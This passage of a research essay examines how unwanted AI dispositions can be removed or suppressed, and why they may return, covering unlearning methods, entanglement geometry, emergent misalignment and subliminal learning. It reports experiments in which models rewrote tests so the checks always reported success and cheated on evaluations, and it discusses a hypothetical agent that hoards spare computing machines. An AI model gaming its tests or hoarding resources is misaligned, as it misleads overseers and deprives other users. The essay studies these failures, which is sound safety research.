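A simple model shows how this could work. Let *p* be the probability that the agent keeps a reserve, and let Δ be the average reward for keeping one minus the average reward for returning the machines. If the agent's tendency depends on one adjustable number *z*, the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), then plain reward training changes it on average by

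$$\Delta z=\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

at each update, where η is the step size. When Δ is positive, hoarding grows, and when Δ is negative, it shrinks. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when hoarding is rare, because the agent seldom tries it and so seldom finds out that it pays. In this model, an agent that starts at 0.1% takes nearly ten times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. Deeper suppression buys time, but it doesn't change the direction.

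If a reserve raises the share of jobs finished on time from 90% to 92%, and each such job earns a reward of 1, then Δ is 0.02 and the hoarding slowly returns. A penalty of 0.03 for each run with idle machines would make Δ −0.01, and the hoarding would slowly decline instead. On the new cluster, where a reserve never helps, Δ is zero without a penalty, so the rewards would neither rebuild the value nor weaken it.

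An agent that had never hoarded could acquire the same value under the same incentives. This kind of return therefore isn't evidence that some of the original value survived removal, and even perfect removal wouldn't prevent it. Some values are more likely to return this way than others. Extra computing power helps with many tasks, so training will often reward an agent for gathering it, while few tasks would reward a preference for red objects.

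None of the experiments tests this argument on a value that developers had removed. The closest is in *From Rebound to Remedy*, where Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that determined their reward. At first, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs failed the rewritten versions too. After about ten steps, they turned to honest solutions but seldom succeeded, because the problems were hard. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with lines that always reported success.

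Wu and Tang then changed how much reward honest work could earn. With easier problems, one model never returned to cheating, but the other, which solved fewer of them, still did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. This supports the idea that the balance of rewards drives the return. But the cheating had faded because it didn't work, not because anyone had trained the models against it. The models also returned to cheating by a new and more effective method.

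A model that has been firmly taught a value can still learn to act against it when training rewards doing so. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on programming tasks where cheating was rewarded. The cheating rate of a model that hadn't been taught the principles rose from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible tasks, and the models that had been taught them also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward the principles during this training didn't reduce the cheating.

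Some of the earlier teaching survived. After the same reward training, the models taught the principles still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the programming ones. But a taught preference for American companies often weakened, even though the new rewards were unrelated to it. A value can apparently erode without any incentive against it, which could make it easier for developers to remove a value but harder to install a replacement.

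Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model mathematically how long a taught rule might last. Their idealised agent counts how often its environment has rewarded completing the task and how often it has rewarded following a rule of conduct, and divides its choices in proportion. The more experience it has had with the rule, the more task-only training it takes to reverse what it learned. Ignoring its starting assumptions, an agent that has seen 1,000 cases favouring the rule will break it half the time after about 1,000 contrary cases, but about 10% of the time after only 111.

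Limited memory makes the agent more vulnerable to contrary cases. If it remembered only the latest 200 cases, 100 contrary ones would be enough to reach 50%, however long it had followed the rule before. Fine-tuned language models may be closer to this limited-memory agent. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* found that opposite training quickly reversed a disposition, regardless of how long the models had been learning it. Brennan and colleagues also found that retained experience mattered in small neural networks, but they don't claim that language models work the same way.

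*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) leaves open whether good dispositions survive later reward training for other abilities. Khursheed and colleagues review studies with mixed results. In one, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reward training. In another, a small share of conflicting examples erased the effects of earlier alignment training.

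Reward training may make a disposition more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits and then fine-tuned it on harmful data. Its scores on three broad tests of alignment fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the same model without the reward training. The researchers suggest that large amounts of reward training might entrench some behaviours more generally. If so, it could also entrench unwanted ones. The agent's hoarding value could therefore be harder to remove than the faults in He and colleagues' organisms, because the agent learned it from rewards for its own actions, whereas the organisms learned theirs by imitating a few thousand examples.

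## Values entangled with useful capabilities

The agent learned both to hoard and to plan from the crowded jobs, so the two may be entangled. Entanglement can exist at three levels. First, the value and the ability may share weights, so adjusting them to change one also changes the other. Second, the two may use overlapping directions. The activations at any point in a network form a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept or tendency often corresponds to a direction in that space. If two directions overlap, shrinking the activations along one also shrinks part of the other.

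The value and the ability can also lead to the same actions. On the crowded cluster, an agent that valued spare machines for their own sake would have claimed the same machines at the same times as an agent that claimed them only to finish its jobs. Even if the two motives used entirely separate weights, no one could tell from the logs of those runs which motive to weaken.

### The geometry of an overlap

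Suppose the value lies along a direction *u* and the planning ability along a direction *c*. Both arrows have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The ability then has a part along the value and a part along some direction *w* at right angles to it:

$$c=0.6\,u+0.8\,w$$

An edit that removes a fraction α of whatever lies along *u* changes each activation *h* to

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot u)\,u$$

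With α at 1, the value disappears and the ability shrinks to 0.8*w*, which is 80% of its original length. With α at 0.5, half the value remains and the ability becomes 0.3*u* + 0.8*w*, whose length is √0.73, or about 85% of the original. Removing half the value therefore does almost three quarters as much damage to the ability as removing all of it.

The change in length may understate the harm to the ability. If later layers still read the ability along its old direction, they receive 64% of the original signal after the value is fully removed and 82% after it is half removed. Further training could adapt those layers to the new direction, so some of this loss might be temporary.

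Developers could protect the ability completely by removing only the part of the value perpendicular to *c*. But 60% of the value would remain, and because that part lies along *c*, this kind of edit couldn't separate it from the ability.

A value may also be spread over several directions. If they are at right angles to each other, removing all of them leaves the ability with a length of

$$\sqrt{1-\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i}$$

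where θ<sub>i</sub> is the angle between the ability and direction *i*. With four directions, each at a cosine of 0.4 to the ability, the result is 60%. If the developers find only three of the four, the ability keeps 72% of its length, and half of an evenly spread value survives. Spreading does little harm by itself, though. Forty random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would take only about 0.5% of the ability's length, because random directions in such a space barely overlap with anything.

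### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Some early evidence of collateral damage came from attempts to remove hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, along with an unlearning method called CUT, which pushes a network's activations on dangerous topics towards those of a novice. CUT reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general exam covering many subjects fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

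The average hid large losses in some subjects. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. Some of this loss occurred because the retain set was general encyclopedia text, so nothing in the training pushed the network to preserve virology. The researchers didn't try to remove the chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

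*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that evaluations still focus on whether the target is gone and whether general ability remains. Neither measure would reveal the loss of nearby knowledge such as virology. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also finds current evaluations too coarse, and scores the damage at three distances from the target. Losing nearby knowledge can even make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security holes might fail to recognise and avoid them.

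This doesn't show that entanglement causes the damage, since some subjects might be harder to remove for other reasons. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this directly by training six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles with different amounts of overlap between biology and everything else. To reduce the overlap, they reserved a small group of weights for biology and let biology articles change only those weights during a set share of training, which ranged from none to all of it across the models.

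They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the models at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the least entangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge as the most entangled one. With the third, they suffered about three-quarters as much, and the measurements were too noisy to separate the models clearly. The researchers acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the overlap, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

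How much of the target survives can depend on both its entanglement and the removal method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that the entanglement of the knowledge in a question predicted how much a model would still reveal after unlearning, but the relationship reversed with a different unlearning method. Developers who know that a value is entangled can expect side effects from removing it, but they can't tell from that alone how much of the value a given method will leave.

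Values can also be entangled with other values. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a Qwen model to place less weight on power and measured the effect across its whole set of values. Stronger suppression of the target had unwanted effects on other values, and the trade-off differed between two training methods. Training the agent to stop hoarding might similarly make it less concerned about finishing on time.

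### When disturbance makes unlearning reversible

Entanglement also affects whether suppression lasts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) suppressed hazardous knowledge in 50 runs and tracked the model's loss on text it was meant to keep predicting well. When that loss had risen by 0.1%, they recorded the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions. They then continued the unlearning and afterward retrained the model on related facts.

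Retraining brought back some of the accuracy, but at most to its level when the loss had risen by 0.1%. For example, if accuracy had fallen from 60% to 50% by that point and then to 30%, retraining might restore it to 50% but no further. A 0.1% rise is tiny, such as from 2.000 to 2.002. Almost nothing that Deeb and Roger unlearned stayed unlearned, and Sondej and Yang think this is because Deeb and Roger had allowed a rise of 5%.

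The proposed explanation is that careless unlearning damages general mechanisms that the network uses for both hazardous and harmless facts. For example, a network can stop naming Paris as the capital of France because it has lost that fact, or because it has lost the concept of a capital. In the second case, later training on almost any related text will repair the concept, and the network will answer "Paris" again.

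To see how much two facts rely on the same mechanisms in a model, Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes that would suppress each of them. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the change for the similarly worded "The capital of Spain is Madrid", but only 0.16 with the change for the same fact about France written in Russian. Suppressing the English sentence would therefore damage the fact about Spain and only partly remove the fact about France.

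The method, CIR, applies the projection from the worked example to the signals that determine each weight change. It finds the directions most common across the training texts and subtracts them before changing any weights, so the update acts mainly on what is specific to the unwanted fact. When the rise in loss on general text was limited to 0.1%, CIR lowered accuracy after retraining far more than two older methods that were allowed a rise of 3%. At the 0.1% limit, neither older method had reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

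The exact threshold of 0.1% deserves some caution, because the researchers chose it by trial and error as the highest value that fitted their runs. They also warn that the method may not carry over to tendencies such as power-seeking. It is fairly safe to treat common directions as irrelevant to a dangerous fact, because the fact appears in few texts. But a tendency may be active in many texts, and subtracting the common directions could then protect the tendency developers want to remove. The agent's concern with having enough machines, for example, probably affected most of its training runs.

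### Which weights an edit changes

Two edits that disturb a network equally can differ in how long they last. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) predict durability from whether an edit falls on weights that matter more for the forget set or for the retain set. Let *W*<sub>ij</sub> be a weight that reads input *j*, and let *x*<sub>j</sub> be the typical strength of that input, measured separately on the two sets. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight's importance for forgetting and for retaining is

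$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^{\text{forget}}_j}{x^{\text{retain}}_j},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^{\text{retain}}_j}{x^{\text{forget}}_j}$$

The forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG, compares these scores with *D*, the squared change in each weight:

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D)$$

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first weight's input has strength 4 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, while the second weight's input has strength 1 on the forget set and 4 on the retain set. Changing only the first weight gives a FRAG of about 0.94, and changing only the second gives about −0.94. Changing both equally gives zero, however large the change is.

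The measure relates to an edit's durability because training can change a weight only when the weight's input is active. If an input is inactive on the retained material, further training on that material doesn't change the edited weight, so the edit persists. The edit is less protected if the new training includes forgotten material, which activates the input again.

Across 30 unlearned models, FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten text returned after retraining on a mixture of forgotten and retained material, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The correlation was −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved, a measure others had proposed. Excluding models made with the researchers' own unlearning method barely weakened FRAG's correlation, to −0.74. However, FRAG separates selective edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks diffuse ones, so the correlation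 may come largely from the gap between those groups.

The paper's own method sets a small share of the weights to zero, choosing those that matter most for the forget set. The next table shows results for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, first after unlearning cyberweapons-related knowledge and again after further training on only the retained material.

| Treatment | Hazardous questions after unlearning | Hazardous questions after retraining | General exam after unlearning |
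|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Selective zeroing | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

RMU hardly touched general ability, but the model regained about 70% of the lost accuracy after retraining. Selective zeroing lasted, but it lowered the general exam score by 12 points. Such a disruptive edit should have been easy to reverse under a simple reading of the 0.1% threshold, but it wasn't. The retraining was much milder than Sondej and Yang's, which ran for 100 passes over related hazardous facts. However, selective zeroing also held up best in the tests with a mixture of forgotten and retained text. The threshold is probably better treated as a warning sign than as a law. Whether an edit lasts seems to depend on whether later training repairs the particular weights it disturbed.

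The formula also shows why shared reasons make it difficult to edit the agent selectively. The forget set would contain runs in which the agent kept machines it didn't need, and the retain set would contain runs in which it needed them. If part of the network received equally strong inputs in both sets, *F* and *R* would be identical there, and FRAG would be zero for every possible edit to that part. An edit could be selective only in parts where the activations depend on whether the job needs the machines.

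### How overlap favours shallow changes

Developers usually train against two objectives at once, penalising both the unwanted behaviour and any damage to other abilities. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, let the first penalty be the square of the value that remains, and the second the square of the change to the ability. If the developers weight the second by λ, the total is

$$L(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^2+\lambda\,(0.6\,\alpha)^2$$

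which is smallest when

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+0.36\,\lambda}$$

The best compromise leaves 26% of the value when λ is 1 and 64% when λ is 5. If the value and the ability were at right angles, the best choice would be to remove the whole value at any λ.

Now suppose the network can instead learn to change its behaviour only when the training jobs' status messages are present. On those jobs the unwanted behaviour disappears and the planning ability is untouched, so both penalties are zero. Once training finds this solution, neither penalty pushes it towards a deeper change, and protecting abilities more heavily only increases this mask's advantage. The same could apply to a change that affects only the opening lines of a plan and leaves the later steps, and the abilities they use, intact.

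The argument shows which solution scores better, but an algorithm that changes the weights in small steps may not find it. Wybitul and colleagues measured damage but didn't test whether their more entangled models also had shallower changes. One way to test this would be to retrain their six models on biology and compare how quickly they recover.

One of Sondej and Yang's runs with an older method gives some evidence that unlearning can conflict with preserving other abilities. Partway through the run, the training on retained text, which protected those abilities, abruptly undid the unlearning. They suspect that the method had damaged general representations, which this training then rebuilt.

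### Dispositions that can be separated

Some bad dispositions are less tightly bound to useful abilities. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers examined emergently misaligned versions of GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction in activation space.

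From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 that had grown most active after fine-tuning on bad examples. They then added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether the model gave malicious answers. The strongest of the ten features they selected was the "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad advice in several fields.

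This is much closer to a single removable direction than the results on knowledge would suggest. The separation wasn't perfect, since the researchers allowed up to 10% of answers to be incoherent when choosing the strength of each intervention. The misbehaviour was also spread over several related features. Adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors.

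Ordinary training also reversed the misalignment quickly. The researchers took a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and made 35 updates, each with four examples of secure code. The misalignment rate fell to 0.1%, or one ambiguous answer. The same number of updates on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 updates. Dubiński and colleagues later found conditional misalignment even after 10,000 good conversations.

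The model trained on the health advice was more likely to show the original fault, writing insecure code, than the one retrained on secure code, although both had nearly stopped giving malicious answers. Apparently, a broad disposition can fade while the narrow habit that produced it remains.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found a less encouraging result in five open models. They calculated how safety and alignment training had changed each model's weights, and took the main directions of that change as candidates for a separate "safety" region. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers, and removed the part of the update along those directions.

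The edit reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, whereas removing directions specific to safety should have reduced only harmfulness. It reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster. The researchers conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, whether good or bad.

The two studies may both be right. Ponkshe and colleagues started from the largest changes in the weights, which probably include general learning. OpenAI's researchers searched the activations for features that controlled the bad behaviour. Training could therefore thoroughly mix a disposition with other learning in the weights and still produce features in the activations that control it with fairly little effect on anything else. Ponkshe and colleagues also examined activations and found that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped,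 but a prompt's topic is different from a model's disposition.

The toxic persona may also have been an easy case. The OpenAI researchers favour the plausible explanation that GPT-4o had already learned to represent such characters in pre-training, and that brief fine-tuning only made one of them more prominent. The model doesn't need that character to write code or give medical advice. Hoarding, by contrast, regularly helped the agent succeed, so the value behind it may not have a feature of its own.

 

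### Losing the end and keeping the means

Removing a value that began as a means to an end poses a special problem, because the means is still useful. An agent that has come to value having machines, for example, should still gather them when a task needs them and lose only its interest in having them for their own sake.

Langosco and colleagues exposed a similar fault by changing the supply of keys in their mazes, and the agent's developers could build pairs of jobs on the same principle. Both jobs in a pair would have the same deadline, status messages and starting number of machines, but one job description would show that the workload will double halfway through, and the other that it can't grow. The following rates are invented.

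| Agent | Keeps a reserve when the job will grow | Keeps a reserve when it can't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| After too strong a repair | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| After a successful repair | 96% | 4% | 92 points |

Developers who measured only needless reserves would choose the agent with the 2% rate, even though it has lost the ability to prepare for growth. They can identify the better repair by comparing how each agent behaves on the two jobs.

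Most real jobs fall between these extremes, and they allow a finer test. Suppose an idle machine costs other users 3 units, and a job that grows without a spare machine causes a delay worth 50. If *p* is the chance of growth, a reserve is worthwhile when 50*p* is greater than 3, so the agent should start keeping one at a 6% chance. An agent that also places a value *v* on the machine itself will keep it when

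$$50\,p+v>3$$

With *v* at 2, the agent starts keeping the machine when the chance of growth reaches 2%. With *v* above 3, it keeps the machine even when growth is impossible. An agent that has learned to dislike reserves has a negative *v*, and at −10 it keeps the machine only once the chance reaches 26%. The developers can vary the chance of growth and find where the agent's choice changes to estimate how much of the old value remains, or how far the repair has overshot.

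An exaggerated fear of delay could produce the same shift. An agent that treats a delay as costing 100 starts keeping a reserve at 3%, and so does an agent that judges delays correctly but has a *v* of 1.5. Doubling the cost of an idle machine distinguishes the two, because it raises the first agent's threshold to 6% and the second's to 9%. The threshold of an agent with neither fault would rise from 6% to 12%.

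The agent's forecasts need a separate check. If the agent keeps a machine because it predicts growth that doesn't happen, the old value may be influencing the prediction. The developers could ask the agent to forecast the same jobs when another agent will run them and the forecaster has no machines to gain. Higher forecasts when it will run the jobs itself would suggest that the value has survived as part of its planning ability.

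These tests measure choices against calculated costs, so they don't need an oracle model. Testing for relearning does, and here it is hard to say what the oracle should be. Wybitul and colleagues could train a model without biology because Wikipedia's articles have topic labels, though some articles on neighbouring subjects still contained biology. Barez and colleagues describe a range of things a network can learn, from single data points to abilities that arise when many simpler ones combine, which become harder to trace to particular training examples along that range.

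An oracle trained without the crowded jobs might be slow to learn hoarding only because it had never learned to forecast growth. The developers could keep the crowded jobs and penalize every needless machine, but that might teach the oracle to avoid idle machines as an end in itself. They could instead add enough jobs where a reserve is useless that the oracle learns when one is worthwhile. This seems the most sensible choice, but the oracle's behaviour would depend on the mixture of jobs, and two teams could reasonably choose different mixtures. The repaired agent's relearning time would then be fast compared with one team's oracle and ordinary compared with the other's.

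## Methods that remove more, and what they cost

When researchers can build an oracle model, it shows that a network can have the wanted abilities without the unwanted material. So the failures described so far can't all be inherent to neural networks. Nearly all of them come from methods that adjust a fully trained network's weights until its outputs look right. Some newer methods instead rebuild the network or intervene during training.

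### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

In the oracle-matching experiment, a fresh network that imitated the oracle was about as slow to learn Korean as the oracle itself. Developers have no oracle, but they can make a rough substitute. Lee and colleagues call the resulting method Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Suppress the unwanted material in the trained network with an ordinary unlearning method.
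2. Use the suppressed network as a teacher, and train a randomly initialised student of the same design to match its next-token probabilities on ordinary training text.

The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher has learned to give almost uniform probabilities on Korean text, the student learns to do the same. Whatever the teacher's weights still hold about Korean doesn't affect those probabilities, so the student can't learn it. In the earlier network with two weights, the suppressed version had weights of 0 and 1 and an output of 0. A student that starts with both weights at 0.01 and trains towards an output of 0 never acquires the teacher's weight of 1. It then needs about 48 steps to learn the task, the same as a network that had never learned it, while the teacher needs 6 to relearn it.

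The experiments mostly support this. With each of three unlearning methods, students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from using RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the suppressed problems right, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uniform-guessing teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance to relearning depends on how well its teacher separated the suppressed material from the material it was meant to keep.

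Distillation can't make relearning slower than the remaining abilities allow. Suppose the weight of 1 were also needed for an ability we want to keep, such as forecasting whether a job will grow. Any student that learned to forecast would end up with that weight near 1 and could relearn the unwanted task in about six steps, as could an oracle. Likewise, the ability to plan well on crowded clusters may be enough to let an agent learn to hoard quickly.

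Distillation may not fix masking, because the student copies whatever its teacher does on the distillation text. If the teacher were the GPT-4o that misbehaved only around code, and the text included coding templates, the student would learn the misbehaviour too. Without such templates, the training would not determine how the student behaves around code. Distillation discards only what the teacher's outputs don't reveal, so it helps only if the developers have already corrected any bad behaviour that appears in those outputs.

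### Damaging the old network first

A fresh student needs about as many updates as the original training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student is a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, and *N* is a set of random values like those in a new network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old weights shrink, and β scales the noise. With α at 0, the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with α and β both at 1, it is a fresh network. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material or has gone through the pretraining text once.

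With α at 0.6 and no noise, the two-weight network's weights change from 0 and 1 to 0 and 0.4. Its output still matches the teacher's, so distillation doesn't change the weights further, and the network now needs 17 steps to relearn the task.

In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to α, and even an α of 0.2 helped. The arithmetic experiment needed an α of at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than the amount of shrinking. At its strongest, UNDO matched a network retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered text, using 60 to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

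The results were weaker on a more realistic task, suppressing weapons-related knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but older methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability. The difficulty was the repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion Gemma had originally trained on. The next table shows the model's accuracy on a general exam after repair, where guessing would give 25%.

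| Shrinking (α) | General exam after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The researchers therefore had to use the mild setting of 0.25. They expect a company with the original data and enough computing power would do better. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. In the small language experiment, a repair with α at 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining text. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, over 2,000 times what the researchers used.

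The researchers also ran into the problem of familiar contexts. The standard forget and retain texts on weapons differ in many irrelevant ways, and the researchers suspect that their unlearning methods learned to tell the two sets apart by those differences, then failed on the test questions. To address this, they had a language model write questions and answers from both sets in the same format. The paired jobs for the agent with the spare machines would serve the same purpose.

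### Acting before the network learns the material

Filtering the pretraining data is the most direct way to avoid a residue, because the network is never trained on the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on the removed topic, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best methods applied after training.

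Filtering needs a label for every document, and cheap labels are poor. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology, although more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Their own method, Selective Gradient Masking or SGTM, tolerates missing labels by confining the unwanted topic to known weights. They tried it on a network with 254 million weights that trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the topic:

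1. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units).
2. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
3. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. The remaining articles could change any weight.
5. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

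They then retrained the network on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it predicted biology articles as well as a network trained on unfiltered text. A weak filter had removed only the biology articles, and a strict one had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
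| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Part of SGTM's lead over the weak filter may come from SGTM producing a slightly less capable network. When the researchers compared SGTM with weakly filtered networks whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability, the two recovered similarly in the later stages. SGTM's advantage over RMU is far too large to explain this way.

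The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved weights handle most of a topic, unlabelled text on that topic mainly changes those weights too, which reinforces the tendency. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the network was as good at Spanish as an ordinary network would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage into the other weights shrank as the networks grew, though the largest network in that comparison had only 64 million weights.

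A third approach suppresses the topic throughout pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most medical fifth of a corpus, then used some of the removed documents for gradient ascent, with one such update after every 50 ordinary ones. They measured how many tokens of medical research text each network had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered network. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million after suppression during pretraining.

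Deeb and Roger found that gradient ascent, among other methods, is easy to reverse when developers apply it to a finished network. It does better here, which suggests that timing is much of the problem. When suppression starts at the beginning of training, the network never builds up medical knowledge that would need to be hidden. But the protection wore off in a longer attack on the two largest models, where the suppressed network ended with about the same losses on medical questions as one whose training had hidden individual medical words.

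The two studies found very different effects from filtering. In one, a weakly filtered network with 254 million weights needed 85 million biology tokens to catch up. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, a filtered network with 224 million weights needed 0.12 million medical tokens. The studies used different topics and texts, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest way to retrain each network. Their filtered corpus also still contained plenty of biology, from which a network can learn much of what it needs to read medical papers. Claims that filtering is durable are therefore hard to judge without details of the material, the attack and the comparison network.

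### Changing the unlearning update

Other researchers have kept to finished networks and changed how unlearning adjusts the weights. Sondej and Yang's method, which subtracts common directions before each update, is one example. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss:

$$L=\ell_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{task}}(w\cdot\theta)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

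The number *w* multiplies the network's output, and the second loss comes from a task on which the network might later be fine-tuned. A large derivative means that slightly rescaling the output would improve performance on the task, so fine-tuning would tend to change the weights strongly. The penalty favors weights that fine-tuning would change less. Training with one task unrelated to the forgotten topic also helped unlearning withstand fine-tuning on other tasks. Across six kinds of later fine-tuning, the method was on average 23% more robust than RMU.

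Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser scales each weight separately. Theirs treats each matrix of weights as a whole, splits its gradient into separate directions, and pushes equally hard along each:

$$G=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

Here Σ holds the strengths of the directions, and the update leaves it out. Choi and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of invented authors, combining forgetting, privacy and usefulness into one score. When a small Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors with NPO, the usual optimiser scored 0.54, the best spectral version 0.67 and a model retrained without those authors 0.72. But another optimiser that scales weights separately reached 0.66, so most of that gain came from avoiding a poor choice of optimiser. They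 also report less recovery under relearning.

### What a student can inherit from its teacher

Distillation depends on the teacher's outputs carrying the wanted behaviour without traces of the removed value. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that look unrelated to it, cast doubt on that. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the original procedure, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student on those numbers and asked it about animals. The student often shared the teacher's preference, although the data never mentioned cats.

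A short calculation shows how this can happen when both start from the same weights. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, and let *J* hold the slopes of the student's outputs, on the training text, with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ by about *J*Δ. One training step of size η towards them changes the student's weights by δ, where

$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

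The step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the text is about. If the two models' outputs differ at all, it moves the student partly towards those weights, which include the trait.

An UNDO student is a shrunken copy of its teacher, so the repair pulls it back towards the weights it came from. The calculation behind this holds only for small differences and may fail when α is large. But at α = 0.25, the only setting that left Gemma with most of its general ability, the student keeps three quarters of every weight. A newly initialized student doesn't share a starting point with its teacher.

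Researchers disagree about whether a common starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because the two networks must translate biases into outputs in the same way. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without it. They gave small models a favourite animal, trained other models on their number sequences, and counted a success when a student favoured the animal more than every control did. These are the results for Pythia, a family of research models:

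| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

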